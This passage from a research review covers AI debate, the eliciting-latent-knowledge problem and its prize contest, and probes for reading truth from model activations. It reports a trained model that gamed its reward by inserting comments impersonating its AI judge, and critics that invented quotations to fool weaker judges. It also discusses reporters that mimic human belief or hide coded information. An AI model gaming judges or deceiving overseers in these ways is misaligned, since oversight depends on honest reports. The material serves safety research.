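| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 74.8%, quotations alone | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | None | 74%, consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | None | 80%, consultancy | 78% |
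| Khan and colleagues | People | None | 60%, judge alone | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | None | 48%, judge alone | 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues, tasks with nothing hidden | Weaker language models | Full | Judge alone | No consistent gain |

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested hiding information from judges because no system was yet cleverer than its judges, so researchers could only make it better informed. But being better informed may not be equivalent to being cleverer. A debater who quotes a story the judge can't see provides facts that settle the question, much as a good search tool would. A judge who can see the whole problem but can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help, and supervising advanced AI will often mean helping such judges.

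### Proofs for debaters with limited power

In November 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption in earlier debate theory that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. In the protocols in their paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation an AI system performs quickly may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. The debaters then have to break it into parts and explore only some of them, which again allows obfuscation.

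*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and the debate continues there.

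Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true. Alice gains nothing by challenging an estimate, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false. But together, Bob's estimates imply that about one of the 100 is false, which is enough to reject a conclusion that depends on all of them.

Honest provers can also lose under this method. If Alice is right but her only argument is a chain of 100 steps that Bob can't verify, he can give the same estimates and her claim fails. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift a little. Barnes and Christiano had already said that debate could be trusted with robust arguments. The new protocol makes it much harder to win with a false claim, but it is still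 unknown whether the important truths have stable arguments.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on this protocol and found that the models exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But their model had about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. They also updated the prover at most 20 times. Given these limits, the result is weak evidence about larger models.

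### The UK AI Security Institute

Irving had left Google DeepMind by then to become chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds safety research. AISI presents the prover-estimator paper on its website. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

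The sketch argues that debate training could produce honest systems if debate gives a trustworthy reward, training converges on good play, the system explores enough alternatives to find that play, and obfuscated arguments don't spoil the result. It is useful mainly as a list of what researchers would have to establish. In July 2025 the Institute also announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. The fund covers alignment in general, so its size is a poor measure of spending on debate.

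### Training and judging in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 returned to tasks where the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a copy of that model criticise the solution. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. On a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

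In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so with only five pairs it's hard to tell whether debate succeeded for these reasons or just works better with stronger models. Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so the useful part of debate seems closer to a single good review than to a long exchange.

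Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method, its intended use in the 2018 paper. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model judging the solutions and supplying the reward. In ordinary training of this kind, the trained model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. In this experiment it learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

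In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to Alice's solution, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Accuracy now held steady after its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

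Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. Without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every time and caused training to fail, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge, although she too began using capital letters and making accusations. These results counted against the central claim of 2018, since a lie often convinced the judge more easily than a careful correction did.

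In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the honesty of Bob, the critic, mostly doesn't matter. Developers keep only Alice's first answer, and they want the harshest possible critic to test it, one that argues against the answer whether or not it is wrong. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year raised accuracy, but the critic's trickery worsened.

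Arcadia Alignment, a new research group, approximated training with less computation by generating many solutions and critiques and keeping the ones that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, though a small effect would have been easy to miss with only 28 questions. If that result holds in real training, developers could get much of the benefit from a fixed critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

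*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), released in October, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and had no hidden documents to quote. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy produced no improvement. Accuracy started low because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic, but even after the debate it was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, which supports the 2018 suggestion that several judges may be better than one.

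AI judges improved much less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters for Google DeepMind's approach because AI judges do all the marking during training, while people only design and audit the process.

### Why debate came back

| Period | Who was working on debate | What they found |
|---|---|---|
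| 2018–2019 | OpenAI, with some follow-up theory elsewhere | The PSPACE theorem and gains on digit images |
| 2020–2021 | Barnes and Christiano | Obfuscated arguments |
| 2022 | New York University | No benefit from one or two turns |
| 2023–2024 | New York University, Google DeepMind and others | Gains when the judge lacked information; doubly-efficient debate |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind | Prover-estimator debate and a sketched safety case |
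| 2026 | Google DeepMind and several small groups | More stable training, some gains with nothing hidden, and critics that trick the judge |

Early interest was modest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analysed the game mathematically and mentions one other experiment, also on images. In 2021 Barnes was still explaining debate and amplification together on the podcast AXRP. The bad results of 2020 and 2022 did more to change what people worked on than to drive them away. The New York group attributed its failures to the format. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both 2022 papers, also worked on the experiments of Michael and Khan. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he called debate between AI systems with a human moderator his group's main agenda.

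New theory does little to explain the return of attention to debate. Doubly-efficient debate appeared in the same month as the first good result with human debaters, too late to have inspired it. Most later experiments also used simple formats that the proofs don't cover. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work by analysing how much checking a debate requires of a human judge, but it is also largely separate from the experiments.

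The same few people account for much of the institutional support. Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Institute, and Brown-Cohen co-wrote both sets of proofs and the papers on DeepMind's experiments of 2024 and 2026. Without Irving, the Institute might well have chosen another method for its safety case. But by 2026 debate had also attracted Arcadia Alignment, a team based largely in Buenos Aires, and Elasky and colleagues, without a founder of the field having joined any of them.

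More capable language models are a better explanation for these newcomers. Irving and colleagues had said in 2018 that debates in ordinary language would have to wait for better models, and Khan's results in 2024 depended on such models. Better models also made the problem more urgent, because developers increasingly use AI judges to reward work that no automatic test can grade. The 2023 result is an exception, because people did the successful debating. The study didn't require a language model, so a laboratory willing to pay the participants could have run it in 2018. Models have since made such experiments far cheaper. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from language models.

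## The latent knowledge report and its prize contest

Debate may help people judge difficult claims, but sometimes the judge lacks a fact that only the AI system has. The Alignment Research Center's December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), examines such cases over about a hundred pages. The Center opened its prize contest the following month.

### The diamond and the camera

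The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical defences that protects a diamond. An AI system operates it because the controls are too complicated for a person. Part of this system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and mark the ones in which the diamond looks safe. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would mark as looking safe.

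This search finds plans that make the diamond look safe, but they may not keep it safe. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A plan that lets the thief do this and leave with the diamond scores the same as one that stops the thief at the door. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a way around any set of sensors, and the owners would have to keep adding more.

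However, the predictor must represent the photograph somehow, or it could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", but they have in mind cases like this one, where something in the model's computation tracks a fact and the model predicts better because of it. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

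### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is with cases that people fully understand. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough to notice, and people label each case with the right answer. The developers hope that the reporter will still tell the truth when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks for the points that contain the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

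| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief tapes up a crooked photograph | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | Yes |
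| The thief puts up a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only for the perfect fake, and people can't label that case correctly because they can't tell that anything is wrong. More examples of the other cases would not distinguish between the reporters. If a perfect fake were in the training data, people would label it "yes", and the human simulator would score better than the direct translator because it would give the same wrong answer. Without such mistakes the scores are equal, and nobody knows which reporter the training would produce.

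### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works in the worst case, however strangely the predictor represents the world. They search for one through a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the failure has to be clear-cut. The model must give a plainly wrong answer even though it has the information to understand the question and answer it correctly. The strategy must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor.

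In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

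The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate or amplification makes these assistants honest. The breaker answers that training a model to predict well may take far less compute than training one that can also explain its predictions. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a system that could say why a protein folds as it does. With the same amount of compute, people would then always understand less than the predictor. It was significant that Christiano, of all people, concluded that debate and amplification would not solve this problem even if they worked as intended.

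Since better data did not seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising features that a human simulator would probably have. The builder might penalise complicated reporters, because imitating a person's whole way of thinking sounds more complicated than looking up a diamond's position. But a predictor could represent the world atom by atom, or in some way that people would not recognise. Translating that representation into human terms could then be more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

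They defend these severe standards by arguing that a method that relies on people not being outsmarted might fail soon after AI systems reach human level, leaving little time to find another. They also point out that researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one in practice. The drawback is that a strategy can lose the game and still work on every model anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues recognise that the problem might be easy in practice, but do not want to depend on that.

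They were optimistic. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance that they would make enough progress within a year to qualitatively change their picture of the problem.

### Rules and results of the contest

Readers proposed strategies before the Alignment Research Center offered a prize, and the Center answered some of them in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. Some proposals relied on extra sensors or experiments to reveal tampering, and others relied on hidden tampering being similar to visible tampering. When the contest opened in January 2022, the Center gave four of these early contributors a total of $11,000.

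To win, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples the Center had published. Its staff condensed these into nine features of a hard case, including that the predictor could be vastly larger than a person's model of the world, and that after a successful break-in, there might be no later action that would reveal anything was wrong. A strategy earned at least $5,000 if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that the Center had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If the Center posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle it too.

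The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the Center's board.

The contest had received 197 proposals by the 15 February deadline. The Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

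Prizes went to proposals that survived the listed counterexamples, even if they did not solve the problem. The Center found a further counterexample to every family of winning proposals, usually by making a more pessimistic assumption about how the predictor works. Its staff also admitted that they made fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

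### Proposals that make the reporter useful to another AI

The most popular family of winning proposals started from the observation that a human simulator's answers contain no information beyond what is in the video. If two situations look identical on camera, a human simulator gives the same answers for both, whereas a direct translator reveals which one contains the diamond. A simple way to use this difference is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator could also vary its answers by choosing at random among all the scenarios that fit the video.

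Many entrants therefore proposed rewarding useful information. They would train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the second AI did well. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations. True answers should help with this, unlike random ones.

The Center's first counterexample was a hidden code. The reporter could answer "Yes", "Yes, it is" or "It is still there", and the second AI could learn that each wording stood for something different about the activations. The reporter would then be very useful without being truthful. It could also hide information in its answers to questions that people had no idea how to answer. The Center thought a reporter would almost always have opportunities to hide information, so proposals with this flaw received only an honorable mention.

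Several entrants proposed repairs that limited the reporter to a few fixed answers, such as yes and no, and required its answers to different questions to be consistent. The reporter could then no longer make up each answer separately, which made a code much harder to construct. To break these versions, the Center had to assume that some facts were almost unconnected to the rest. For example, a reporter could say anything about the far side of the moon without contradicting what it had said about the vault.

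Questions about the vault have the same weakness, so leaving out questions about the moon would not remove it. Once tampering is possible, many stories fit the video, and the reporter can use its choice of story as a code. Even its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera could be part of the code. The Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that such a code could be built efficiently, and it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

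### Proposals that limit what the reporter can see

Another family of proposals tried to use the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor has to represent the theft before it can compute how the theft will look on camera. A direct translator can therefore answer early, using a few intermediate results, while a human simulator apparently needs the finished video. Entrants proposed penalising reporters that used many activations, or whose activations would let another model reconstruct the video.

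Christiano and colleagues had already described a thief who defeats a simpler version of this idea. The thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that stops at the first available answer reports that the diamond is safe, because predicting what people will believe takes fewer activations than finding out the truth.

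The weakness comes from letting the reporter choose which activations to read, so some entrants gave it a fixed set for each question. That works if the predictor always stores the diamond's position in the same place. But a predictor might instead keep a running list of statements about the world, in whatever order it infers them. An honest reporter limited to a fixed set of activations would then often be unable to find the answer.

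Others showed the reporter a random selection of activations, hoping that some selections would contain enough to tell the truth but too little to simulate a person. However, if simulating a person takes far fewer activations than telling the truth, nearly every selection that lets the reporter tell the truth also lets it simulate a person.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as P, went further and proposed that a separate model compress the predictor's state into a summary that could be used to answer many questions but not to reproduce the video. The Center's counterexample was a compressor that itself simulates a person and stores only what that person would believe. The Center wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a summary, and conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". This is one of the contest's more encouraging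 results for anyone who cares more about real models than about the worst case.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed a different test, which penalises a reporter when its answers change sharply between nearly identical situations. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the untouched room. Over ten attempts the screen goes up faster and faster, until on the tenth it appears between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost identical answers, but a human simulator switches from saying that the diamond is gone to saying that it is safe. It is hard, however, to measure from inside the predictor how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its activations very little but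 reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers jump.

### Why so many people took part

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years, and offered their report as a more precise discussion. They also put unusual effort into the presentation. Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work at the Center, spent about 100 hours on the project, mainly making the report accessible to more people, and an illustrator drew the vault and its thieves. A reader who knew Christiano's earlier posts commented that they had been hard to fit together, and that this was one of the first to explain the whole argument. Christiano's reputation had changed little since those posts, so this is some evidence that framing helped the report attract attention.

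The game gave outsiders a more manageable task than solving alignment. They only had to make one move that the breaker had not yet answered, and they had a dozen earlier moves to learn from. Some people made proposals before the contest, with no promise of money.

Karnofsky encouraged people to enter, even if they had no intention of working for the Center. He argued that playing the game would help them judge how hard alignment is, and that the field was too young to require much background reading. But he warned that most players would spend more than half their time understanding the rules. He needed 20 to 30 hours himself. One forum user worried that his endorsement would attract so many entries that the Center would end the contest early. Karnofsky sat on the Center's board, so his support was not independent, but it was a good reason for people hoping for a career in AI safety to pay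 attention.

The prize money was also generous for the work involved. Cotra estimated that someone with her background could produce an entry in about 20 hours and have a 50% chance of winning $5,000, an average of $125 an hour before counting the chance of a larger prize.

An earlier contest provides a rough comparison. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *From Announcement* reported over 40 entries for a general alignment prize, which ran for two months in late 2017 and paid its six winners $15,000 in total. The latent knowledge contest drew nearly five times as many entries in less time. Christiano helped run both, so his involvement alone can't explain the difference. But the later contest paid almost four times as much per entry, and more people were probably interested in alignment by 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the diamond example and how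 much from the money.

Entrants could also hope for a job at the Center, which was about a year old and had only two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky described finding new staff as the contest's main purpose, and said that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. Winners were offered a free trip to California to meet one another. Someone from the Center wrote on the forum that a newcomer with a technical degree who produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours would be a fairly good fit for alignment research.

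The presentation let outsiders take part, and the early proposals show it could attract work without a prize. But the prize money, Karnofsky's endorsement and the prospect of a job all came within about a month of the report, so any of them could account for most of the 197 entries.

### What the contest achieved

The Center was surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, and found several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to its staff. It also reported that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and that they were more similar than it had expected. The contest therefore produced few new ideas for its cost.

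The contest did better at teaching. One of its major purposes, as stated in the rules, was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. If newcomers independently reached the same ideas as the Center's researchers after a few dozen hours, many of them must have learned how those researchers think. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety later wrote that the main benefit had been seeing the method of proposals and counterexamples in use. Another winner, who had joined LessWrong only a month earlier, said the award was an incentive to try harder.

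The evidence about recruitment is much weaker. It consists of comments from two people who did well or enjoyed the exercise, which don't show how many entrants went on to do alignment research. Several people credited with winning ideas were already established in the field, including Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. The contest didn't bring them into the field, but it did get them to spend time on the same problem as the newcomers.

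In April 2022, two months after the deadline, Xu summed up about nine months of work at the Center. He thought the researchers had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. That is lower than Christiano's estimate in December, but because the figures come from different people, they don't show that anyone had lost confidence.

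Critics doubted that a solution would accomplish as much as the Center hoped. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten reproduced, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that advanced AI might improve suddenly, partly through changes outside ordinary training, and develop concepts that the reporter couldn't interpret. A reporter able to keep up would be a very powerful system, and developers would need some other way to make sure it was honest. Christiano and colleagues had intended the worst-case standard to cover alien concepts, so that part of the objection is mainly a doubt about whether a solution exists. Sudden changes outside training are a more serious difficulty, because the Center's strategies all work by shaping what training produces.

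*Is ELK enough?*, a forum post based on work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes plausible cases in which even a direct translator would answer "yes" no matter where the diamond was. A reporter can only pass on what the predictor represents, and some predictors may never represent the diamond's location, even when the plan contains enough information to determine it.

A later review on LessWrong praised the report's packaging and ranked it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. The reviewer valued that it had focused many people on one question at the same time. The reviewer also thought that the problem was older than readers realized and that it remained open. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page still called it an open problem in October 2025.

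By then the name and the problem statement had spread well beyond the contest. The Center had turned to the mathematics of informal reasoning to look for a solution, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project had started its own experiments from the problem posed in the 2021 report.

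## Work on latent knowledge after the contest

By the end of 2022, researchers were working on latent knowledge in two ways. The Alignment Research Center continued to look, mostly through mathematics, for a method that works in the worst case. Researchers at universities, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind experimented on existing language models.

### Checking why the diamond appears safe

In November 2022, Christiano and Xu set out the Alignment Research Center's new direction in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose developers have many videos in which the diamond stays in the vault, and they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. They try to explain why the predictor expects to see the diamond. Perhaps the predictor represents light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, so it expects each frame to look like the one before.

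When the predictor's output shows the diamond in a new situation, the developers check whether this explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same even though the original atoms are gone, so the explanation no longer applies. The developers can then reject the plan, even though no person could have spotted the theft.

The Center calls this check mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, many of which are harmless, whereas this version looks for an unusual process inside the model. The method needs a precise definition of an explanation. Mathematical proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that a huge network will predict a stable diamond, so the Center turned to heuristic arguments, the informal reasoning that mathematicians use to estimate quantities they can't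 calculate exactly.

The basic rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to. For example, about one number in 21 near a billion is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about one in 215. Arguments about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes improve it further. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but estimates of this kind agree well with actual counts.

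The Center wanted an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that would revise its estimates in this way whenever it received a new argument. The 2022 paper listed properties that a good estimator should have and left open whether any estimator has them all. The Center's researchers were still working out what to require of an estimator in 2024, when they published *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*.

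Researchers meant to produce the explanation with heuristic arguments and use it to detect anomalies. Suppose that tampering accounts for at most one in 10,000 of the training videos in which the diamond appears. The developers don't know which parts of the explanation describe tampering, so they consider every way of removing parts that together account for no more than one in 10,000 of those videos. If any shortened explanation fails to account for the diamond's appearance in a new case, they assume something is wrong.

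This test may reject good plans too. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence against a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to appear in the picture. The Center suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, the diamond's staying in place explains both the picture and the weight, whereas a thief has to fake each of them separately.

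Christiano wrote that the Center was dividing its research about equally between defining explanations, finding them in trained networks, and using them to detect anomalies. He thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

### The Center's turn to estimation

In 2025 the Center reorganised its work around the more concrete goal of predicting how often a network produces some output, such as a catastrophic one, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one in a million inputs. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Researchers could estimate the three chances from about three million samples, whereas they would need about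 10¹⁸ samples to observe a catastrophe.

The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same amount of time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. In an early version of the principle, the "explanation" could simply state the answer. The Center closed this loophole by requiring a single explanation to help with many related questions.

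The main result so far is a method for estimating the average output of a simple, untrained network from its random weights alone, which the Center reported in May 2026 in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the Center's algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, they were often slower on actual hardware, and they rely on the weights being random. The Center compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step.

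It also opened a new contest in 2026 to improve these algorithms. Progress on this task is far easier to measure than on the 2022 one, and entrants can now get help from AI. Henry (2026) discloses in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that Anthropic's Claude proposed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the write-up under his direction.

Anomaly detection has meanwhile become much less central. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of the Center's researchers, lists it as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner". He can't say how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at the Center could. So after more than three years, the part of the plan meant to distinguish a real diamond from a fake still had no precise mathematical statement.

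Christiano came back to run the Center in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of research. A few people outside the Center have taken up the research too. For example, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) examines a related conjecture that surprising behaviour in a network always has an explanation.

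Interest may have been limited partly because it was hard to know what to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes having trouble turning the latent knowledge problem into experiments on current models, though the problem seemed to make sense philosophically.

### Contrast-consistent search

Other researchers were running experiments on latent knowledge by the end of 2022. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed a way to read yes-or-no answers from a model's activations using a probe trained without any correct answers. A method that needs no labels would avoid the main problem in the 2021 report, which is that people may be unable to label the difficult cases.

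Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers give the model a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations each time. They then subtract the "Yes" average from every set of "Yes" activations, and the "No" average from every set of "No" activations, so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. The probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true, written p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

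Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, a number that is lower for better outputs. The loss has two parts:

Consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

Confidence = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence part penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
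|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get a final answer. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The last line of the table has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their evaluation, they chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

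"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, with questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. Contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. For one of the models, contrast-consistent search did slightly worse than prompting.

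In a test more relevant to alignment, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of incorrectly answered questions. Most models were little affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%, which suggested that the activations could contain a right answer when the output was wrong. But starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the drop may have been due more to the unusual format than to the false answers.

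### Other features that satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve the lowest possible loss under Burns and colleagues' consistency rules. This contradicted Burns and colleagues' argument that few features other than truth would satisfy those rules.

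A probe can have a loss of exactly zero if its outputs depend only on whether a question has an even number of words. If the number is even, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version of the question and 0 for the "No" version. If the number is odd, it outputs 0 and 1. The loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero. For example, this probe confidently answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has three words.

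The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether it would, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On unaltered prompts, contrast-consistent search was good at identifying whether a review was positive. On the altered prompts, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to identify perfectly which word had been added.

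Real data are unlikely to contain anything so blatant, so another experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the proposed answer. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state her opinion but explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies.

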